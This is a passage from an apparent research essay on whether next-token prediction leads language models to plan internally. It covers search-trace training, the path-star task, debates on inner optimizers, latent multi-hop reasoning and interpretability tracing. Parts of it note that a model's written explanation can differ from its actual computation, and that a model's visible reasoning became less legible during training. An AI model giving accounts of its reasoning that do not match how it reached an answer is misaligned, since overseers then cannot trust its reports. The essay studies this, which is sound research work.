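These were narrow tasks with unlimited synthetic data and only one correct way to proceed. On less uniform tasks, errors can build up quickly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test of OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, in which each extra operation in a chain of simple text manipulations cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, five more operations would reduce it at least 32-fold.

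### Training on recorded searches

A model trained on text that records abandoned attempts can learn to recover from an error by going back and trying something else. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Stream of Search*, using Countdown puzzles with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They wrote 12 search programs that differed in the order they explored possibilities and how they scored them. The programs generated 500,000 search records, of which only about 57 percent reached a solution.

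The researchers then trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch, with the same number of training updates. One learned from the search records, including the failures, and the other from the shortest correct solution to each of the same 500,000 puzzles. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 percent of the puzzles, while the model trained on shortest solutions solved 25.73 percent. The search records contained correct solutions to only 285,000 of the training puzzles.

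The model trained on searches averaged about two arithmetic errors per record and still solved half the puzzles, since a puzzle counted as solved if a correct solution appeared anywhere in the record. It did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but its task was harder because it had to do the arithmetic itself, while the programs used outside code to compute the result of each move.

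The model had to work out which option to try next, and it didn't copy any one program. Its searches most resembled depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another, but the overlap in the positions they visited was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 would mean identical searches. After further training on its own successful attempts and on a reward for short, correct solutions, the model solved 36 percent of previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the 12 programs had solved.

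The model trained on tidied derivations had to choose a good first operation without writing out any search, and it still solved a quarter of the puzzles. In the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4, picking a legal expression at random would succeed about 0.2 percent of the time. Either the network did some search internally or it had learned good rules of thumb about which operations tend to work.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to that model, because a recorded search contains many attempts and a tidied solution contains only one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) corrected for this by letting a model trained on direct solutions make many independent attempts with a similar amount of computation. The independent attempts did better than the single long search on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. Recorded search can therefore teach a model to search, but writing the search out isn't always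 the best use of its tokens.

### Learning when to check and when to turn back

Later work on the same puzzle used models already trained on ordinary text. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues applied identical reinforcement learning to two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. In this kind of training, a model writes attempts at a problem, and each update makes the successful ones more likely. Both models scored low at first. After 250 updates, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

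From the start, Qwen sometimes checked its results and turned back from dead ends, while Llama rarely did either. Qwen's scores and the length of its answers rose sharply after about 30 updates, as these habits became more common. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a model already does at least occasionally, so the researchers suspected that Llama showed these habits too rarely for training to strengthen them.

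They tested this by training Llama briefly on worked examples before the reinforcement learning began. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to show particular habits. After training on examples with backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen had, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. When the examples were meaningless placeholder text of the same length, Llama finished at about 30 to 35 percent, roughly the same as without any examples.

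An example with a wrong answer can show a model what to write after an attempt fails, even though it can't teach the solution. The experiment therefore suggests that Llama's main weakness had been choosing the next step. It could already do the individual sums well enough to benefit from learning how to choose.

A model can learn the same habits from web text, although they are rare even in mathematical pages. Gandhi and colleagues selected pages that showed them, had a model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. An equally large set of mathematical pages without the habits, rewritten in the same format, brought little improvement, so neither format nor size can explain the difference.

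### Predicting which step comes next

A tidied derivation doesn't show how the writer chose each step, so a model has to learn that for itself. Models fail to do so, for example, on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs, now called the path-star task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example with twelve arms in which the correct route is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Finding the 12 requires tracing the links back from 2, but once the 12 is written, finding the 6 is a simple look-up.

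Bachmann and Nagarajan call this look-up the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The cheat is always correct, so more data doesn't discourage it, and they argue that even unlimited data wouldn't fix the problem. Because the cheat works for every later step, the model can learn to trace the route backward only by being trained to predict the first one.

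If the cheat causes the failure, hiding the earlier steps during training should fix it. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with this method, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it did not work consistently.

Frydenlund's later experiments led him to a different explanation. He confirmed that a standard eight-layer model fails on graphs with only nine points, even with 100 million training examples. But the same kind of model learned the task when he made small changes to the training. One change was to hide some of the earlier steps at random. If the 12 is hidden, for instance, the model can find the 6 only by tracing back from 2 to 59 and from 59 to 6, which is most of the tracing needed to find the 12. The later steps then become easier versions of the first one. Another change was to have the model predict all the remaining points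 on the route at each step, not just the next one.

Frydenlund concludes that avoiding the cheat isn't essential. In his view, the task is hard because it contains no simpler subtasks that build up to the first step, and any change that creates them can help. This weakens the claim that next-token prediction can't teach planning. But every fix worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also cites work by Saparov and colleagues on other kinds of graph, in which transformers had trouble learning to search larger graphs even when they wrote out a depth-first search.

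Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu (2024) found a much more favourable case in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem described many quantities that depended on one another, such as the number of bags in a classroom, and the model had to find one of them. Some of the quantities were irrelevant, and the solutions in the training data calculated only the ones needed, each after those it depended on.

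The model learned to write solutions to new problems with few or no unnecessary steps. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal vectors and found that the model had already worked out which quantities it needed before it wrote the first step. The text never stated which quantities were needed, so the model had learned to do that part of the planning internally.

Frydenlund's account plausibly explains why the two results differ. In the mathematics problems, the model has to pick a relevant quantity at nearly every step, and the choice gets easier as fewer quantities remain. Short problems also provide practice for long ones. Each path-star example has one hard choice, and no easier choice resembles it. Varying how often the hidden choice recurs while keeping its difficulty fixed would settle whether this explanation is right, but neither group ran that experiment.

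The mathematics result supports the premise that a model can predict a planner's next step, but it also changes the argument's conclusion, because the model did this partly by planning before it wrote anything. A text that spells out each calculation can still teach a model to do unwritten work when choosing which calculation to do.

### Whether the written steps carry the computation

A model may write the same steps as a planner without using them. It could reach an answer inside the network and then write a derivation that leads to it. The limit on depth rules this out when the chain of dependent results is long enough. If the model can't track the books through a thousand instructions in one pass, but gets the final order right by writing out each intermediate order, it must be using what it wrote. If a problem can be solved in a single pass, the model may or may not be using its written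 steps.

One way to check whether the content of the steps matters is to replace them with meaningless text. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models did no better when they wrote a row of dots before answering than when they answered at once. Models that learned from placeholder examples in the 2025 Countdown experiments showed a similar result. Both results count against the idea that models benefit just from having more tokens to compute with. The Countdown result is weaker evidence about whether any particular answer depended on its steps, because the experiment changed the examples a model learned from, not the steps it used to answer.

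Qwen's behaviour in the same experiments suggests that a model can write out part of a computation and do the rest inside the network. Early in its reinforcement learning, it wrote out its checks, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it wrote one attempt after another until it found one that worked, without saying that the earlier ones had failed, so a reader would have to work out why it had moved on.

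The steps may add nothing on easier questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The models already scored well when they answered directly, and writing out their reasoning didn't improve their scores. Their explanations may be accurate, but the models didn't need to write them to answer correctly.

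## The argument that missing steps force the predictor to do the thinking

When a text gives only a conclusion, a model has no written steps to follow. It might make a rough guess or work out the missing steps itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argued in 2023 that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. He was answering a common belief that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Others have further concluded that a good enough predictor has to reproduce the writer's thinking inside the network.

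### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky's starkest example, a list of hashes each followed by its plaintext, poses the same problem as the list of products and their prime factors. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one, so a model would have to crack each hash to predict the plaintext.

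His other examples include the results section of a scientific paper, which a model could predict only if it knew how the experiment would turn out. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a good deal of knowledge about that person, even though making the mistake takes no skill. Anyone can make up nonsense words, but only an extraordinary mind could hear three of them and give the fourth a 20 percent chance.

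Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days on some texts, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in about 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". A rapper can take an hour to write a verse, but the model gets the lowest loss if it can work out the next line immediately.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the criminal's name. Sutskever said that a model able to predict the name must have figured out who did it from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues add that the mystery's writer may never have made that deduction, because a writer can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

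### Five premises

Yudkowsky did not conclude that models simulate writers. He thought it would be surprising if they came to think as humans do, because their task is different and harder. To get from his examples to a network that carries out the writer's planning, one needs five premises:

1. A model can't reach a low loss without the results of the hidden steps.
2. No cheaper method predicts the text as well.
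3. The necessary computation fits in a forward pass.
4. Training finds that computation.
5. The computation resembles the writer's own planning.

Each of the five premises is true in some cases and false in others. If all five were true of text written by people who plan, training on that text would produce planners inside the network, and these would be inner optimizers.

### What a low loss requires

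Finzi and colleagues built a task in which the text leaves out something the predictor needs. A program fills a row of 32 cells with random 0s and 1s and then updates the row four times. At each update, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The model gets the starting row with some cells missing and has to predict the final row.

With h cells missing, there are 2ʰ ways to fill the gaps, so a predictor that makes full use of the rule has a total loss of about h bits on the final row. The models reached this loss. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network learned to try every way of filling the gaps and rule out candidates as more of the final row appeared. The program that produced the text knew the whole starting row, so it only had to apply the rule.

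So a low loss can depend on steps that are missing from the text, but a model can also stay at a high loss. Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky with an imaginary version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if training produces a player that wins 33 percent of its games, that player does no better than guessing. Breaking the code would reduce a model's loss by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per move, but the model might never achieve any of that reduction.

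The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection. He agreed with Yudkowsky that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human ability, but he thought we can infer little from this about what any actual model would learn. In his example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we learn almost nothing about how they think from the difficulty of that task. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to reject the ceiling.

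They also disagreed about Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being human. Kulveit said the two can be compared only at a stated level of performance, since predicting everything a human eye will see is also a task without limit. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on text is much easier than matching humans at what they do. The first premise can therefore be relied on for perfect prediction of many texts, but not for the level of prediction that models actually reach.

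### Cheaper routes to the same prediction

Someone who has read many murder mysteries can often guess the culprit without following the clues. The first person the police arrest is usually innocent, and a minor character who keeps reappearing is worth suspecting. A model could learn these patterns from thousands of novels, so predicting the right name would not show that it had worked out the culprit from the clues.

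The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes this tendency with the phrase "neural nets are lazy". Parts of a network that memorize examples or pick up on superficial features learn fastest. The essay also gives a reason to expect large models to learn general methods. A network may be able to store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take up, but text from the whole internet contains far more sums than it can store. At some point, the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them all.

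*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* makes a similar argument about search. A fixed rule has to work in every situation the model might face, whereas a search can find the best action for the current one. The advantage of searching grows as situations become more varied and more of them are new.

How far this goes depends on how much computation the search takes. In the 2024 dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, habryka and dxu discuss where rules of thumb stop being enough. dxu's example of an easy case is tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly by following a few rules. As problems get more complex, dxu expects search to win out unless it takes too much computation. habryka would once have expected search to win out on problems much easier than those from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and was surprised by how far models had come by working one token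 at a time. But those models can write out long solutions, so their success doesn't show that rules of thumb are enough within a single pass.

Finzi and colleagues saw both methods in another experiment with rows of cells. The rule created small patterns that travel along the row and collide. One transformer had to predict the final row directly, and another could write out the rows in between. When training compute was limited, the direct model did better, apparently by learning more and more about how the patterns move and interact. Above a certain amount of compute, the model that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly.

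In that experiment, the model that could write out its steps seems to have learned to simulate the process, while the one that had to leave them out learned shortcuts. The result comes from only one artificial system, but it is some evidence against the idea that hiding the steps pushes a model toward simulation.

### Hours of writing and a single pass

Yudkowsky's point about time also gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. A model that immediately predicted a line a poet took an hour to find would be impressive, but a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to do this. Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) that there are some texts that no next-token predictor of reasonable size can predict.

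Some texts are easy to check once complete but hard to continue. Suppose a text consists of a long logical formula followed by values of true or false that satisfy it. To give the right probability to the first value, a predictor needs to know whether any solution begins with "true", and for some formulas this is extremely hard to find out. Unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, the number of parameters needed to predict such texts grows faster than any polynomial in their length, regardless of the amount of data or training.

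Lin and colleagues' result concerns the hardest cases and what happens as texts get longer. Much hidden thinking is easier, and the time a writer spends is a poor guide to the serial depth a model needs. A poet might consider twenty rhymes one after another, while a network could do so in parallel. Kulveit notes that people can also rap without preparation. The model doesn't start from scratch at the word it is predicting, since it can use results from earlier positions.

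habryka thinks that one forward pass could accomplish any task a human can do, though it might have to be a "really really long" one. For an actual network, the third premise has to be tested one kind of hidden step at a time.

### The debate about lookahead

Even if a computation fits, training may not produce it. In 2020, contributors to the Alignment Forum, an AI alignment research website, debated whether GPT "wants to mesa-optimize", meaning whether next-token training pushes a model toward an internal search. John Maxwell argued that it does, using beam search as his example. Beam search generates text by keeping several promising continuations, extending each by a word, and dropping all but the most probable.

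Maxwell imagined a poem about cheeses in which the most obvious next word is "orange". Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so a poet who thinks ahead might choose "marigold". A model that looked ahead to how the poem could continue would give "marigold" a higher probability. If the poet did write "marigold", the model's loss would be lower, and training would reinforce whatever computation it had used to look ahead.

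One commenter objected that an ideal next-token predictor gains nothing from looking ahead. Let x be the next word and y everything that might follow it. Then

p(x | text) = Σ_y p(x, y | text)

The probability of "orange" is already the total probability of every continuation that begins with "orange", so an ideal predictor that explored all those continuations and added up their probabilities would get back the number it started with.

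The equation is correct, but it describes a predictor that has already finished learning. A model in training doesn't have the right probabilities yet, and it could compute them using some form of lookahead. The same commenter conceded that an efficient method might include something like an approximate beam search. Maxwell replied that he was interested in the computations training might favour while the model was still imperfect.

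Another participant doubted that lookahead would help much in practice. People write to tell readers things they couldn't have guessed, so predictions become unreliable after a few words, much as weather forecasts do after a few days. The model also can't infer with certainty who is writing or why. In a post about bad rhymes, for instance, "orange" might be the right guess after all.

Still, looking ahead by a word or two is often useful. One commenter gave the example of choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. They thought a model would do this by representing the phrase or idea it was in the middle of, without running a search. Maxwell had suggested that a model could learn which words are easy to rhyme. Looking ahead helps predict the cheese poem only because the poet looked ahead, and a rule against ending lines with "orange" would provide much of the same benefit.

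Predicting the next token well is also a different problem from finding the best complete text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that finding a model's most probable complete sequence can be hard even when its next-token probabilities are quick to compute. So even a model with exactly the right probabilities would not necessarily have a good plan for the whole text.

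### One-token and many-token reasoners

The 2024 dialogue relies on a similar distinction. habryka describes a language model as a 1-token reasoner, which tries to get only the next token right. An n-token reasoner would try to get the next n tokens right together, and would sometimes write an unlikely word because it made the later ones easier to get right. Given a very long problem, for example, it might restate the question before the original left its context window. A model trained on human writing does this only as often as people do. Under teacher forcing, it also never has to continue from words it chose itself.

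dxu replied that the next token can depend on a plan extending far beyond it. If a superintelligent planner had written the training text, a model would surely need something like search within each pass to predict it well. habryka agreed, and added that such a model would have to be superintelligent itself long before its imitations succeeded.

A comment on the dialogue points out something the term "1-token reasoner" obscures: because of attention, the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Training can therefore teach a network to prepare results it will need many tokens later, but it doesn't teach the network to choose a word for the sake of what comes after it. Reinforcement learning on whole answers, which Gandhi and colleagues used with Countdown, can teach this because it rewards early words for leading to a correct result.

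### How strongly training favours a computation

Kulveit argues more broadly that a predictor with limited resources does best to use them where they reduce its errors most. Modelling a stranger's mind closely enough to predict a made-up word would take enormous effort and reduce those errors very little, so he expects such a predictor not to do it.

A simple measure of the pressure on a model to learn a computation is

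pressure = share of tokens that the computation helps to predict × average bits saved on each

Working out the missing steps helps the model only to the extent that it predicts the text better than the best method the model already has. Training can lead the model to learn this computation only if it fits in the network and can be reached through small improvements.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose murder mysteries make up 1 percent of the training text and reveal the culprit once every 100,000 tokens, so that one token in 10 million is a reveal. With eight suspects, a model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 3 bits on the name. Rules of thumb reduce the loss to 1.5 bits, and working through the clues reduces it to 0.5, which is only 1 bit better than the rules of thumb. The table compares this with two other computations.

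| Computation | Share of tokens it helps with | Bits saved on each | Average saving per token of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead to choose "a" or "an" | 1 in 50 | 0.2 | 0.004 bits |
| Keeping track of what each character knows | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 bits |
| Deducing who the murderer is | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.0000001 bits |

On these figures, the pressure to choose the right article is 40,000 times the pressure to solve murders. But the computations overlap. The pressure to keep track of what characters know is a thousand times the pressure to do deduction, and a model that can keep track already has part of what it needs to find the murderer. A rare skill may need little extra training if it mostly reuses common ones.

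*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, which the network learns in order from the most used to the least used. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, this explains why the loss also falls as a power law when models and datasets grow. If this account is right, larger models should learn rarer computations.

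The condition about reach rules out some computations that would save many bits. Cracking the hash of eight random lowercase letters would save nearly 38 bits, but a partial or approximate crack would probably save none, so training has no small improvements to build on. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs show that training can also miss an easy computation that would save 2 bits.

A computation can be important to the people who use a model even when training puts little pressure on the model to learn it. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. These tokens barely affect the average loss, so a model may be slow to learn them.

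### Thinking in order to predict, and thinking by predicting

Christiano thought the loss alone left open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or via predicting what a person would say. A detective novel would be an example of the first if the model worked out who the murderer was and then used the result to predict the name. In the second case, the model would write one human step after another and reach the conclusion the way a person would.

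Christiano suggested a test in which a model first predicts how a news story will turn out, and then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected each method to have its strengths. The direct forecast can draw on a great deal of knowledge about news stories that people lack, while the written reasoning uses steps that help the model for the same reasons they help people.

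He agreed that a perfect predictor would do nearly all its thinking in order to predict, and would have little use for copied steps. But he expected AI to transform the world long before models came close to perfect prediction, so he thought experiments should settle the question.

Reasoning in writing also gives the model more forward passes, so in this test the direct forecast should follow an equal amount of meaningless text. Ideally, the model should have learned only from predicting text, since reinforcement learning can improve written reasoning in ways unrelated to imitation.

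The thinking a model does to predict a text doesn't have to resemble the writer's thinking. Yudkowsky compared it to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which isn't best done by becoming like a handaxe. Christiano agreed that GPT is probably poorly described as first working out who is writing and then simulating that person, even if much of its ability comes from copying human thought processes.

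habryka describes the gap in terms of mental states. If a model could see every state a person's mind passed through, it could learn the rule that leads from each state to the next. Text contains only the words that some of those states produced, and dxu recalls Yudkowsky's description of them as "shadows" of thoughts. Many different processes could leave the same words behind, and training has no way to prefer the human one unless it also predicts better or is easier to learn.

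Kulveit suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to repeat the process that caused it. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and so writes 52 − 38 = 26. A model can predict the child's next wrong answer by making the same mistake on the next problem. A random slip has no such process to repeat. A model's computation is therefore most plausibly like the writer's thinking when the steps are short, regular and easy for a network to carry out, and least plausibly so when the deliberation is long.

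### Alternatives to simulating the writer

If a network predicted a planner by comparing the planner's options itself, it would contain an inner optimizer, at least while predicting that text. The optimizer would pursue the writer's aim, and that aim could change from one text to another. But a model can predict hidden thinking without simulating it, in at least four ways.

The hash of the word "password" appears on many web pages, so a model can memorize the word and its hash together. Lin and colleagues show that a large enough lookup table can match any distribution over texts, but the table may have to grow exponentially with the length of the texts. Recalling a memorized answer requires no search, so it isn't evidence of an inner optimizer. Memorization also doesn't help with a hash the model has never seen.

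Avoiding "orange" at the end of a line and suspecting the recurring minor character are rules of thumb. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes mesa-searchers, which run an internal search, from the wider category of mesa-controllers, which also includes thermostat-like strategies and memorized actions that steer toward a goal. A collection of good rules could therefore behave much like a planner without searching. Maxwell found this less worrying than a general search, because rules learned for one purpose are harder to reuse for planning in unexpected areas.

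A predictor can use a different algorithm from the writer's. A model that factors 8,633 does something the writer, who multiplied 89 by 97, never did. The same is true of Finzi and colleagues' models if they eliminated the possible starting rows one by one. Such an algorithm may well contain a search, even if the writer did no planning. But the search is for an explanation that fits the text, which is a different aim from the writer's, so finding it in a network would not show that the network had taken on anyone's goals.

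A model can also predict text without deciding which hidden thought produced it, by assigning a probability to each possibility. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) considers sequences produced by a system that moves between hidden states, and shows that a network needs to represent only the probability of each state given the sequence so far. A model can handle the seller who claims to have another buyer in this way, by learning how often such sellers are bluffing, with no search or inner optimizer. This works if the model can learn the probabilities from frequencies in other text. It can't do that for a new Countdown puzzle, where it has to find the 16 correct expressions before it can give each one a probability of 1/16.

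## What models work out inside one pass when the steps are left out

The simplest hidden step is a single missing fact. The sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono" leaves out that John Lennon performed the song. A model that predicts "Yoko Ono" may have identified Lennon and then recalled his wife, or it may have learned to associate *Imagine* with Yoko Ono from thousands of web pages. A correct answer doesn't show which happened, so researchers have looked inside models and written questions that can't be answered from such an association alone.

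### Two facts with the link left out

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 for the intermediate answer that a prompt leaves unstated. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated answer is Stevie Wonder. At the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", they converted the network's internal vector into word probabilities, as if it were the final output, and measured the probability of "Stevie". In about 70 percent of cases, the name's probability was higher than when the prompt described someone else, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

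They then altered the vector to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder. In about 60 percent of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both effects appeared together in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. That is weak evidence for the average prompt, since two unrelated effects that appear 70 and 60 percent of the time would appear together 42 percent of the time. But for up to 23 percent of question types, both effects appeared in more than 80 percent of cases. The first step became clearer in larger models, but the second did not.

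Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, first tried to remove the shortcuts. They discarded a question if the model still gave the same answer when they shortened it to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out what a vector represented, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it in words. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the link first became readable around layer 9, at the last word of the song's title. The final answer became readable around layer 13 or 14, at the end of the prompt, as one would expect if the model looked up one fact and then the other.

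The order matters because a network runs through its layers only once. Transformers seem to store many facts in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose layer 20 stores the fact that Lennon performed *Imagine* and layer 10 stores the fact that he married Yoko Ono. The network identifies Lennon only after it has passed the layer where it could have looked up his wife. So it can correctly answer who performed *Imagine* and who Lennon married, but still fail when asked who the performer of *Imagine* married.

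Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that models got wrong even though they answered each half correctly. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer, so that the layers in between could process it again. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's vector they moved. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so the figures show how many failures could be corrected if the layers were chosen using the known answer.

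### Facts that no one had written together

A filter removes only the shortcuts it tests for. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by making up the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the 693 invented couples, the training data also included the answer to the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The researchers tested the models on the combined question for the other 243.

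The models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a random city from the other answers.

Layer order can't be the whole explanation. If it were, facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so the models should have got about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, but the models still failed. In another experiment, they added a training signal that rewarded the models for representing the spouse in an internal vector. The models learned to do this for the couples in the training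 questions but not for new ones.

The proposed explanation is a mismatch between the vectors the network uses for a name as output and as input. The network learns from "Russ is married to Hay" to produce a vector that makes it output "Hay", and from "Hay was born in Showing" to respond to the vector it receives when "Hay" is in the input. Nothing in this training makes the two vectors alike. Writing the name solves the problem because "Hay" then becomes part of the input.

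The models did better when one of the two facts was real. After learning only that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and answered about 20 percent of the combined questions. No document could have contained these answers, so the model must have combined the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues did not explain why one real fact helped, but a possible reason is that "Scala", unlike "Hay", had already appeared often in text both as an answer and as a subject.

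The models also did better than chance when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Models therefore combine facts more easily when people have already written them together. This matters for predicting human text because writers usually leave out links their readers will find obvious.

Other studies have found the same unevenness. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that success varies from one subject to another and that higher layers often fail to use a link the network has correctly retrieved.

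### How far newer models get

Predicting a very large amount of text may do little to teach this skill. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters after training on up to a trillion tokens. The test's seven short sentences contained three people's birth years, statements that three others were born in the same years as them, and a question about one person's birth year. The models scored at least 99 percent when the prompt included that person's birth year directly. When they had to infer the year from another person's, most scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

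Larger commercial models do much better, even with facts they have to recall. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine real facts people have little reason to mention together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5 percent.

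GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step ones. The next table gives the results for two later models, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer).

| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, with filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
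| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt marked an answer wrong if it came with any reasoning, and estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

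Filler had not helped earlier models, so the gain is new. Filler gives a network more positions to compute at in parallel, but no more layers. So if Gemini 3 Pro can answer a question with filler but not without it, the necessary chain of steps must fit within its layers, and a shortage of layers can't explain the failure.

Recalling facts seems to be much of the difficulty. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so each step only required finding a matching entry. With the tables and the question repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75 percent of the four-step ones.

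These experiments show that a model can supply a missing step, but they can't show much about whether it thinks like the writer. Working out the element from Tesla's age requires finding the age first, so a person, a database program and a neural network would all follow the same order. Distinguishing a model that simulates the writer from one that reaches the same answer another way requires a task that allows more than one method.

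### Addition by a different method

Adding two numbers is one such task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does it. They built a second network that approximates the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 9". They then mapped which features activated which others for a given prompt, and tested the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

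The researchers started with a two-step question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The map also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was using the intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time, so the question of which one a model uses may have no single answer.

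The model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. In one, it estimated the sum at near 92. In the other, it used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens), but the tracing showed no such procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Its explanation resembles the ones people write, but it calculates by whatever method worked in training. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study also gave plausible reasons that did not match what had influenced them. Addition is a clear case of a model reaching a writer's answer without following the writer's steps, even though it could write them out.

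The same features also helped the model predict text whose writer had not done any addition. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the model predicted the year, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active. The researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The writer presumably copied the date, so the model did a calculation that the writer had not done, much as it would have to when factoring a product that someone made by multiplying.

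### A rhyme chosen in advance

Poetry gives a result closer to what a writer might do. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model added:

*His hunger was like a starving rabbit*

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. In the map for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for making comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

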